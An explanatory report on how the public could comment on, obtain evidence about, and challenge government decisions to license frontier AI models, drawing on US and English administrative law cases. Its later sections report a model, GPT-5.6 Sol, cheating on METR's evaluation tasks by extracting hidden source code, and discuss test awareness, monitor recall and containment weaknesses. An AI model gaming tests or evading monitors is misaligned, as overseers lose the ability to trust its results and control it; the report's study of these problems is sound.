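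After the ruling, an agency planning an impact statement must still announce it and, under amendments from 2023, ask the public for comments on alternatives and effects. That could matter for a federal permit to build a power plant for a data centre. It would probably achieve little for permission to release a model, since the main dangers, such as cyberattacks, are not effects on the physical environment. An agency would also have a good argument after *Seven County* that the data centres are separate projects. The export-control exemption would be an obstacle here too, because people normally bring NEPA cases under the APA.

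English law imposes no general duty to consult the public, even on general rules. A duty can arise from a particular statute, from a promise or an established practice of consulting, or in rare cases because failing to consult would be plainly unfair. A minister with the power to license models could therefore decide on an application without consulting anyone, unless a statute required consultation or an earlier promise had created a duty to consult.

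The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty to which the UK and the EU belong but the US does not, imposes a much stronger duty in environmental matters. For activities on its list, such as large power stations and chemical works, the authority must inform the public concerned early, while all options are open. It must take due account of their comments and give reasons for its decision, and they must be able to challenge that decision in court. The duty applies to individual permits, where the APA has a gap. The list does not include training or releasing an AI model. The treaty can also cover unlisted activities with significant environmental effects, but a model's ability to write malware would not count as an environmental effect.

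### Who may sue

A person who may comment cannot necessarily sue. To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the decision caused and a court could remedy. A company that is refused a licence can easily meet this test, but someone who thinks the government should have refused a licence will find it much harder.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decision to loosen the rules on the drug mifepristone. They did not prescribe or use it themselves, and the Supreme Court found the links between the decision and any harm to them too weak to let them sue. A hospital that fears a newly approved AI model would similarly have to show that attackers are likely to choose this hospital, and that they would do more damage with this model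 than with those they already have. Hugging Face could make a stronger case against a decision to let OpenAI's agents run again, because the same agents had already attacked it.

Congress can make it somewhat easier to sue by giving people a procedural right, such as a right to comment on a licence. Someone denied that right does not have to prove that their comment would have changed the decision, but the decision must still threaten a concrete interest of their own. General concern about AI is not enough, so lawsuits will tend to come from people who want a model released. An agency worried about losing in court therefore has more to fear from refusing a licence than from granting one, even if it has received strong comments against the release.

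### One model, four routes

Suppose that a company wants to release a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and officials fear that it could break into hospital networks. A hospital group wants the release delayed until someone has tested for this. A software firm in Ohio, with some of its staff in Canada, has built a product on an early version. The government could handle the matter in any of these ways:

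| Route | Who gets notice | Who may comment | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule that models above 10^26 operations must pass a hospital-network test | The public, unless an exception applies | Anyone | The developer; the software firm if the rule costs it money; the hospital group only if it can show a concrete injury |
| Individual licence for this model | The developer; others only if a statute requires it | No general right, though outsiders may write in if they hear of the application | The developer after a refusal; others if they have standing |
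| Export-control letter | The developer alone | Nobody on the letter; the public on the earlier identification of a technology under section 4817 | The developer or the software firm, but without the APA's right of review |
| Voluntary agreement to delay the release | Whomever the parties choose to tell | Nobody by right | Usually nobody |

The hospital group does best under the general rule. It could explain which old medical devices a realistic test should include, and the agency would have to consider the point. But the group would be commenting on the test that all such models must pass, not on whether this one had passed. It might also have to wait, because Mark and Scher think an agency would need new authority from Congress to run an approval scheme, and they worry that rulemaking is too slow to keep up with AI.

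Under a licence, the agency would look at this model's actual results, which the hospital group cares about most. But the group would have no right to be told about the application unless Congress had added one. An agency could combine the two routes by taking comments on a general rule that sets the test, then licensing each model against that test. People would at least know what the developer had to show, even if they could not comment on how well it had done so.

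The software firm has a stronger case than the hospital group for standing to challenge an export-control letter, because its position resembles Legion LegalTech's. Legion's complaint relied on a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also called the harm to its business "existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

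Standing doesn't restore the right of review that section 4821 removes, so Legion had good reason to argue that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted. Courts will sometimes hear such a claim even without the APA. The government also lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to set aside. The hospital group would have no reason to challenge a letter that gave it the delay it wanted. If the government later withdrew the letter, the group would have no right to comment on the withdrawal either, and would struggle to show standing.

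Under a voluntary agreement, the software firm could not easily sue the government over a delay that the developer had accepted, and the hospital group could not insist on a test. An agreement can also grow out of a compulsory measure. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he listed undertakings that covered standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The public had no right to comment on the original letter, which concerned two existing models, or on the undertakings that it led to.

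## What must an authority disclose before a comment can count?

Since 1973, US courts have made agencies publish the technical studies and data they rely on for a proposal, early enough for people to criticise them. Section 553 of the APA, which gives people the right to comment, does not mention these studies. If an agency proposed a test for AI models, a hospital group could use the published material to examine why the agency chose that test. English courts and the Aarhus Convention impose similar duties, which can also apply when an authority decides on a single project or product.

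### A cement kiln and a smokehouse

The US disclosure duty comes from a dispute over dust from cement plants. In August 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting new plants to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of material fed into the kiln. It said it had based the limit on tests at existing plants, and it published a short account of the results. More than 200 parties commented. The EPA adopted the limit in December but did not release the details of the tests until the following April, when manufacturers were already challenging the limit in court.

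One manufacturer gave the details to Ralph Striker, an engineer who had designed dust controls for cement plants. The EPA had reported emissions of 0.202 pounds per ton at a plant in Pennsylvania, well below the limit. Striker thought the testers had sampled the dust so badly that the true figure was around 0.404, about a third above the limit. If he was right, the EPA's evidence that the limit was achievable came from a plant that exceeded it.

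The case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules. The court first sent the record back so that the EPA could consider Striker's analysis, but the agency merely added it to the file. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the court sent the record back again and told the EPA to reply. The judges wrote that an agency should not base rules on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. They did not require the EPA to suspend the limit in the meantime or to answer every complaint about its tests. A commenter has to show why a mistake might have affected the result, as Striker had done with his calculations.

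Some useful criticism did not depend on the withheld details. T. E. Kreichelt, who had written a government study of cement dust, told the EPA in a comment on the proposal that one test was too few to support an emission limit. He added that the successful test was done at a dry-process plant, and that no test showed whether wet-process plants could comply. Kreichelt could make these points from the published summary, but Striker needed to know how the testers had taken their samples.

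The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disclosed even less about a rule on smoked fish. After several cases of botulism in the early 1960s, in 1970 it required processors to heat every fish to 180°F for 30 minutes, or to 150°F if they used more salt. Nova Scotia Food Products, which smoked whitefish, had commented that high temperatures would "completely destroy" some types of fish. The FDA did not say whether the rule was commercially workable for whitefish, and it had shown commenters none of the science behind the rule.

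The company did not comply, and in 1976 the government sued. The FDA's data came out only during the lawsuit. The company objected that researchers had injected ground fish with millions of spores, far more than fish carry in nature, so a milder treatment might have been enough. The trial judge refused to hear this evidence, because a court normally judges a rule on the material the agency had when it made the rule. The company could not have raised the objection in 1970, because it had not seen the tests.

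In *U.S. v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977), the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, agreed that the evidence came too late but held the rule invalid as applied to the company. In the opinion, which Justia reproduces, the judges compared hiding the basic data to rejecting comments altogether, because people who do not know what the agency knows are unlikely to write anything that would impress it. They also noted that all eight cases of botulism from whitefish reported between 1899 and 1964 involved vacuum-packed fish, and that the industry had since given up vacuum packing. Because this was an enforcement case, the court could not send the rule back for new comments.

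### Forty decibels or twenty

In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for carrying internet traffic over power lines. The wires give off radio energy, which can interfere with nearby radio users. The FCC limited the strength of these emissions and concluded that the remaining risk was "small and manageable".

An engineer can check whether a system complies by measuring the signal close to the wire and calculating its strength farther away, which depends on how quickly the signal fades. The FCC assumed a fall of 40 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. The American Radio Relay League, which represents amateur radio operators, thought 20 decibels might be more accurate.

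Decibels express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. For field strength, the number of decibels is 20 × log₁₀(E₁/E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the two strengths. A fall of 20 decibels therefore means the field is ten times weaker, and a fall of 40 means it is a hundred times weaker.

Suppose an engineer measures a field of 3,000 microvolts per metre 3 metres from the line. The FCC's general limit for most of the disputed frequencies was 30 microvolts per metre at 30 metres. Under the FCC's assumption, the field at 30 metres is 3,000 ÷ 100 = 30, so the system just passes. Under the League's, it is 3,000 ÷ 10 = 300, which is ten times the limit, or 20 decibels above it. The choice of assumption matters less if the engineer measures farther from the line. Between 10 and 30 metres, the field falls ninefold under the FCC's assumption and threefold under the League's, so the predictions differ by a factor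 of three.

The League sent the FCC its own analysis and three studies by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had also reported that the signal did not fade at the rate the FCC assumed. The FCC replied that nobody had sent new information that made "a convincing argument" for a change. In *American Radio Relay League v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit majority found this reply far too brief and told the FCC to justify the 40 decibels in light of the British studies or choose another figure.

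The FCC had also withheld parts of its own engineers' field studies of emissions from power lines. It said it had relied partly on five of these studies. When the League first asked for the studies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), it got one document. It asked again after the FCC adopted the rule, and in December 2004 it received the five studies with parts blacked out. One blacked-out page still had its heading, "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (high-frequency broadband over power lines).

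The judges read the hidden passages in private and found summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and conclusions about the methods. They did not say in their opinion whether the passages discussed the 40-decibel assumption, but the passages could matter even if they did not. A reading such as the 3,000 in the example is hard to interpret without knowing where the engineer stood or how the staff allowed for distance. The League could see figures that the FCC had used to call the risk low, but not the staff's account of how reliable they were.

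The court held that the FCC could choose which parts of a study to believe, but could not withhold the parts that might count against its decision. It ordered the FCC to release the studies in full and take comments on them, but left the rule in place. The League lost its main point in 2011, when the FCC kept 40 decibels as its default while letting operators work out the actual rate at a particular site. But the FCC also made the rules somewhat more protective by raising the amount by which systems must be able to cut their signal on a frequency from 20 to 25 decibels.

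### The dispute over the duty's legal basis

Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, accepted in his separate opinion in *American Radio Relay League, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* that earlier decisions bound him to order disclosure. But he thought those decisions were wrong because he found nothing in section 553 about disclosing studies.

The Supreme Court case *Vermont Yankee* (1978) concerned an Atomic Energy Commission rule that assigned numerical values to the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, for use in licensing individual reactors. According to *Taking the Path Less Travelled* (Brooker, 2016), the Commission heard oral comments on the rule but did not allow cross-examination or compulsory exchange of documents. The D.C. Circuit found this inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act generally sets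 the most procedure that courts may demand, though agencies may add more.

The majority in the radio case replied that the procedures in *Vermont Yankee* had no basis in any statute, whereas the duty to disclose follows from section 553, which requires agencies to give people an opportunity to comment. People cannot meaningfully comment on a study that only the agency has seen. This reading is reasonable, but its limits are unclear. Cross-examining the agency's engineers would also produce better comments, yet the Supreme Court had held in *Vermont Yankee* that judges could not require it.

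Judge David Tatel, who agreed with the majority, gave a second reason. Section 706 of the APA tells courts to review "the whole record", and a judge who sees only the favourable parts of a study cannot do that. His argument avoids some of Kavanaugh's objection because it relies on different words in the statute. But a court could satisfy section 706 by obtaining the full study after the agency has made the rule, which would be too late for people who needed the study to write their comments.

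Brooker proposes to drop the court-made duty and let people request the studies under FOIA. That would solve the problem of statutory text, but in the radio case, the League had asked once and received a single document by the time the FCC adopted the rule. For this to work, commenters would need a way to make the agency answer before the comment period closed.

Kavanaugh also had a practical complaint, that judges had turned a simple procedure into a "laborious, seemingly never-ending process". This would be a serious problem for an agency regulating AI. If it tested a new model late in the process and wanted to rely on the results, it might have to reopen the comment period, and developers could release another model in the meantime.

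### What an agency can still keep back

An agency can avoid disclosing a study by not relying on it. Tatel acknowledged that this lets agencies leave some staff reports out of the record altogether. Still, an agency with one reassuring and one alarming evaluation of a model would be taking a risk if it cited only the reassuring one. In *Kent County v. EPA* (1992), the D.C. Circuit made the EPA add to the record internal documents showing what its own experts thought about a central question. In the cement case, the EPA's lawyers told the court that the tests were not the main basis for the limit, but the D.C. Circuit held the agency to what it had said when it made the rule.

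Staff also do not have to publish their reasoning about published evidence. The duty to disclose does not cover data that merely clarifies or expands on what people have already seen, and it does not always cover the raw data behind a study. In 2002, according to Physics Today's *Scientists decry proposed EPA rule to end secret science*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the EPA could use the conclusions of scientific studies without making the underlying data available. Many of the health studies behind pollution rules draw on confidential information about individuals, so an agency limited to fully public data would have to ignore some of the best evidence that pollution harms people.

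The judges in the smoked-fish case made an exception for trade secrets and national security, but did not need to explain how it would work because the FDA's data involved neither. The FCC had argued that its redacted passages were internal deliberations, but the D.C. Circuit held that an exemption for opinions and policy advice does not cover scientific findings. The FCC claimed no other kind of confidentiality. These cases therefore give little guidance on whether an authority must disclose a developer's unpublished test results, or a classified evaluation of whether a model can break into a network.

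A challenger must also show prejudice, meaning that the missing information affected its ability to comment. It was enough for the League to show that it had something useful to say and might mount a credible challenge, without proving that it would have changed the rule. Challengers must still explain what they would have done with material they have not seen. The headings on the blacked-out pages made this much easier for the League than it would be for someone who received no pages or did not know that the study existed.

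### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

Courts still enforce the duty. In January 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sent back a Department of Transportation rule on how airlines disclose extra fees, but did not strike it down. By February 2026 a larger group of the court's judges had done so. Fox Rothschild's *Parties Trade Post-Argument Letters Over EPA's PFAS Hazardous Substance Designation* (2026) reports that the judges all agreed to strike down the rule after the department conceded that it had not sought comment on a study "critical to the Rule's issuance". Because of that concession, the later ruling is more useful as a guide to the remedy than to how important a study must be before an agency has to disclose it.

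Business groups challenging an EPA rule quickly cited the ruling in the D.C. Circuit. The EPA had listed PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, as hazardous substances under the federal clean-up law. It had published an economic assessment with its proposal, but released a much fuller cost analysis only with the final rule. The challengers said people should have had a chance to comment on the fuller version.

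The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA*, decided on August 18, 2026. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*, the court treated the later analysis as a logical outgrowth of the earlier assessment and the comments on it. An agency regulating AI could probably also publish a preliminary risk assessment and refine it after comments arrive. It would be at greater legal risk if it based its decision on an entirely new evaluation that first appeared in the final rule.

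A related dispute concerns technical standards that private bodies write and sell. Agencies often make such a standard binding by naming it in a rule without printing its text. Readers may have to buy the standard, or use a website that lets them read it but not copy it. Under federal publishing regulations, an agency must summarise the standard in its proposal and explain how people can reasonably obtain it, but does not have to make it free. Lisa Milice, a parent, challenged this practice in a case about a safety standard for infant bath seats. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because she had filed it too late, and did not decide whether the public was entitled to free access.

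The same problem could easily arise with AI. The International Organization for Standardization already sells a standard for managing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001. If an approval rule simply required developers to follow a standard like this, people without a copy could not tell what the agency was proposing.

### A locked spreadsheet in England

English courts treat this as a question of fairness. They usually apply the principles from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, a 1985 case about a council's plans to reorganise its schools. Under the Gunning principles, an authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. The principles normally apply whenever an authority consults, even if it did not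 have to.

How much detail an authority must disclose depends partly on whom it is consulting. In *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014), the council had consulted low-income residents about cutting their help with council tax, and had given the impression that its funding left it no alternative. The UK Supreme Court held the consultation unlawful because the council could have raised council tax, cut other services or used its reserves instead. The residents needed to know about these options, but they did not need an economic model to discuss them.

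The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on whether treatments are worth their cost. It recommended donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, for patients at the moderate stage but not the mild one, and drew heavily on an economic model in a spreadsheet to decide this. NICE gave drug companies and other consultees a read-only copy, so they could see the formulas and results but could not change an assumption and rerun the model.

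Eisai, which sold the drug, sued, and in *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* (2008) the Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to release a fully working version of the model. Consultees needed it to test the model's reliability, for example by checking whether a small change in one assumption would reverse the conclusion. NICE had argued that the read-only copy was enough and had raised confidentiality and the extra time and cost, but the court was not persuaded that these reasons outweighed the unfairness. NICE released the model and took further comments, but it kept the restriction until a new appraisal in 2011 recommended the drug for mild Alzheimer's as well.

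The duty to disclose has limits. England's Environment Agency consulted the public on letting a cement works in Rugby burn tyres, but did not publish its staff's modelling of dust pollution. The Court of Appeal thought this unfair but let the permit stand because newer data had made the modelling out of date. In *R (Edwards) v Environment Agency* (2008), the House of Lords also left the permit in place. Lord Hoffmann worried that consultation might never end if an agency had to publish its internal working documents for comment. Kavanaugh made a similar complaint, but the English judges could weigh the harm from delay in each case because they were not interpreting a statute like section 553.

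### The Aarhus list

Article 6 of the Aarhus Convention specifies in more detail what people must be able to see. For the activities it covers, the authority must give the public concerned free access to all the information relevant to the decision that is available at the time. This includes at least:

- a description of the site and of the activity's physical and technical characteristics, with an estimate of expected residues and emissions
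- a description of the significant effects on the environment
- the measures planned to prevent or reduce those effects
- a non-technical summary of all this
- an outline of the main alternatives the applicant has studied
- the main reports and advice the authority has received by the time it informs the public, in accordance with national law

The summary is for people who cannot use the technical reports, and it does not replace those reports. The US duty to disclose depends on what the agency relied on, but under Article 6 an authority could not leave out a relevant report merely by not citing it. National law does have some influence over which reports and advice people get.

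An authority can still withhold information to protect public security, commercial secrets or intellectual property. Under the treaty, it must interpret these exceptions narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure, and it cannot use commercial secrecy to withhold information about emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. In *Križan* (2013), a Slovak landfill case, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities could not use commercial secrecy to withhold the planning decision on the landfill's location. They could correct the mistake later in the administrative process only if every option was still open.

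### Evaluation data, and the model itself

Suppose a US agency proposes that models trained with more than 10^26 operations must pass a hospital-network test, and sets the pass mark after testing ten existing models. The duty to disclose technical data fits this case well. The agency would probably have to publish the scores, explain how it ran the tests, and include any staff warnings in the same reports. It could reasonably withhold the exact test questions because developers might train their models on them, and the 2002 ruling would support that position. But Striker found the apparent error in the cement tests by examining the procedure, and a commenter could argue that the questions are a large part of the procedure in an AI evaluation.

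If the agency were licensing one model instead, neither section 553 nor the disclosure duty that courts have based on it would apply. Tatel's argument from section 706 might still help, because that section covers licences as well as rules. A judge could then see the full evaluation, but only after the agency had decided and somebody with standing had sued. The argument would not help with an export-control letter, because Congress has exempted those from section 706 too.

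A statute could apply the Aarhus list to AI licences. The public would then get a description of the model, its likely effects and its safeguards, along with the main reports to the authority and a plain summary. They would also learn which alternatives the developer had considered, such as releasing the model to fewer customers. The list does not clearly include raw test data, and it does not provide for a working copy of the model. The exception for public security would also matter more for AI models than it usually does for projects such as landfills.

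These doctrines offer less support for giving commenters access to the model itself. The cement manufacturers already had their own kilns, and Eisai had its drug and trial results, so they wanted the authority's workings. Most people commenting on an unreleased model would have neither the model nor the authority's workings.

*Eisai* does not solve this. The court ordered the release of a spreadsheet that people could run, but that spreadsheet was NICE's method of assessing the drug. The closest equivalent in an AI approval is the software that scores the tests, or a risk model that turns the scores into an expected number of successful attacks. An authority could often release these without releasing the AI model.

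There is still an argument for going further and letting commenters test the model. If the authority's main finding is that the model refuses dangerous requests, the obvious way to check is to vary the requests, much as Eisai wanted to vary NICE's assumptions. The authority would answer that letting everyone do this amounts to releasing the model before deciding whether to release it. That objection is much weaker against supervised access for a few outside experts. *Eisai* would also support such limited access better than access for everyone, because NICE's consultees were themselves a defined group, mainly companies, professional bodies and patient organisations.

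## What would a commenter need to know about a frontier model?

Even if the hospital group from the earlier example won the right to comment on the model it fears, and the authority had to disclose whatever mattered, the group would still need to know what to ask for. The conclusion that a model is safe enough to release depends on a series of judgments, and one bad judgment can make it wrong even if the rest are sound. Developers now make most of these judgments themselves, under safety policies they write. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares twelve such policies.

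### From the risk to the test score

A developer starts by choosing which risks to look for. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. It excludes persuasion, whereas Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation. A commenter needs the list of risks, the reasons for leaving others out, and the threat model for each risk, which describes how the developer thinks the harm could happen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A hospital's IT staff might notice that the developer had considered attacks on hospital servers but not attacks through the outside firm that maintains the scanners remotely.

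A capability threshold is the level of capability at which stronger safeguards apply. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The 2021 baseline matters a lot because an authority that compared each new model with the previous one might find that every release added little, even though the risk had grown considerably over five releases. A commenter therefore needs to know the threshold's exact wording, its baseline, and the test result that the developer decided beforehand would count as crossing it. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. That is reasonable while the science is young, but it makes it easier for a developer to decide afterwards that a worrying score falls short of the threshold.

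To judge the evaluation itself, an outsider needs the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the human results used for comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, criticises reports that describe a model as "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. That expertise matters because a model that beats the average virologist is much more alarming than one that beats the average undergraduate.

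Testers can also underestimate a model if they do too little elicitation, the work of drawing out what it can do. They may give it poor instructions, too few tools or only one attempt. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 20 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Some developers also report results only for a model with its safeguards on, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, and these results can understate what the model could do if somebody got around the safeguards. So a commenter needs to know which version of the model the testers used, what tools it had and how many attempts it got.

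### From the safeguards to the terms of release

In the hospital case, the safeguards might include training the model to refuse, a separate program that screens requests, and a team that closes suspicious accounts. It would help a commenter to know who tried to defeat these safeguards, how long they had, how much they knew about the safeguards, and which attempts succeeded.

Some risk will remain even with safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk, which leaves open how much is acceptable. A commenter needs to know how often the developer estimates the harm could still happen, how bad it would be, and who accepted that risk. They also need to know what the developer's conclusions assume. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that its most capable models would not require a pause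 if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. An outsider wanting to challenge this conclusion would ask for evidence that staff follow those safeguards.

The expected benefit is hard to separate from the risk. OpenAI expects some of AI's largest benefits to come from the same capabilities it tracks as dangerous. A model that finds flaws in hospital software helps both the staff who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. The hospital group would want to know what this model can do for defenders that existing models cannot, and how much of that benefit would remain if only vetted defenders had access.

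Finally, the evidence has to match the terms of release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a given context. An argument that supports releasing a model to fifty supervised companies may fail if anyone can download it. A commenter needs to know who will get access, to which version, with what tools, and what would make the company withdraw it. Results for an earlier version are a poor substitute for results for the one being released. According to press coverage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want.

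### A hundred clean tests

Suppose testers ask the model 100 times for help with attacking a hospital, and it never gives a harmful answer. Let p be the probability of a harmful answer to one request. If the tests are independent, the probability of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

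Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 100 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned doctors not to read zero observed complications as zero risk.

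The number of harmful answers at a 3% failure rate depends on how much people use the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. At 3%, a million similar requests would produce 30,000 harmful answers. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but testers can't establish that with only 100 tests. They would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the upper bound to one in a million.

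The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones users will send, and that the tests are independent. If the testers reworded one request 100 times, they may have learned little more than from a handful of tests. Attackers will also look for whatever the testers missed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to forecast failures at the scale of real use from far fewer test requests. It uses a continuous measure of risk that grows predictably with the number of requests. A developer with good data might therefore say more than 3/n allows. To challenge such a forecast, a commenter would need the measure and the requests used to calculate it.

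Clean results are weak evidence of improvement too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of using 520 tests to distinguish a model from one that is half as likely to cause harm. If the two rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the worse model has about a 59% chance of passing all 520 tests and the better one about 77%, so a clean run would do little to show which model was tested. By contrast, one harmful answer that others can reproduce proves that the model can give it. An outsider who finds one has therefore contributed evidence that a long list of clean tests cannot outweigh.

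### Eleven hours or 270

A measured capability can be just as hard to interpret. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long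 tasks had no data left. METR (2026) considered none of these figures robust.

The right way to score stolen answers depends on the decision. A company using the model for programming would rightly count them as failures. The hospital group worries about break-ins, so it might consider the theft the evaluation's most relevant result. To argue this, it would need to know how many attempts involved cheating, on which tasks, and what the model did in each attempt.

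METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A commenter would need those scores as well as the time horizon to dispute the conclusion.

### What anyone can know before training

A commenter should ask whether the company is planning a pre-training run or a reinforcement-learning run. Unlike pre-training, reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, which the developer can test beforehand. The developer often also has copies saved from earlier runs.

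Besides stating its planned compute, a developer can forecast a larger model's performance by fitting scaling laws to its own smaller models. Such forecasts work best for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and lower is better. A forecast that perplexity will fall from 10 to 8 does not directly show whether the model will learn to break into a network.

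OpenAI wants capability limits across the industry to be based on perplexity and other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI published because it calculated them with internal code.

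Smaller runs can give evidence about behaviour as well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it did smaller-scale training and tests. This is sensible, but a larger model or a longer task may bring new problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Forecasts from a smaller model can probably miss such failures too, since even tests on the trained model can.

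Plans for security, monitoring and stopping are easier to examine because the company can specify them before the run. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An outsider could ask what a model might do in that hour, whether staff can meet the deadline overnight, and who can overrule the pause.

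It is harder to know how many violations never trigger an alert. A monitor's recall is the share of real violations that it catches. A company can measure recall on kinds of misbehaviour it already knows, but 95% recall on those would be weak evidence about recall on a new kind. Unknown weaknesses in containment are similarly hard to count. OpenAI resumed its frontier reinforcement-learning training on October 1 with added safeguards and no internet access. Three weeks later, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

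### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The idea of using safety cases for development as well as release goes back at least to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

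Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, track whether it recognises that it is being tested, contain it securely, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. The training run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal use or release.

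Before the training run, a colleague who did not help write the safety case would write a dissent report looking for weaknesses in it, and the training team would have to reply. Senior research and safety leaders would then review the case, and each could veto the run, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Internal oversight bodies would also see the case, and auditors would get enough access to check it. The dissent report might well be the most valuable document for a commenter, because someone with inside knowledge would already have identified the weak points.

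OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. OpenAI still judged its own safety cases. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that outside auditors would solve this problem. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), he argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects confusing documents, unprincipled judgments and strong pressure to continue, so that companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. He is writing mainly about release, but his objection applies at least as strongly to training, when there is less evidence.

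This is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof, but a weaker reason not to require one, because a written argument lets readers see which claims have evidence behind them and which depend on somebody's confidence. Still, the hospital group could easily struggle to follow a safety case several hundred pages long, and would need a clear summary or a specialist's help.

### Who could use the information

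Much of what a commenter needs to know is not especially technical. Some of it would mean little to someone who has never designed a test, and even an expert who had every published document could not answer some questions.

| Subject | What any careful reader could do | What a specialist could add | What requires access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and thresholds | Spot a missing risk or an odd comparison year | Judge whether the route to harm is realistic | Check whether the model crosses the threshold |
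| Clean test results | Divide 3 by the number of tests | Judge whether the requests are varied enough | Try new requests |
| Capability scores | Ask how the score changes under another rule | Rescore the published attempts | Repeat the tests with better tools |
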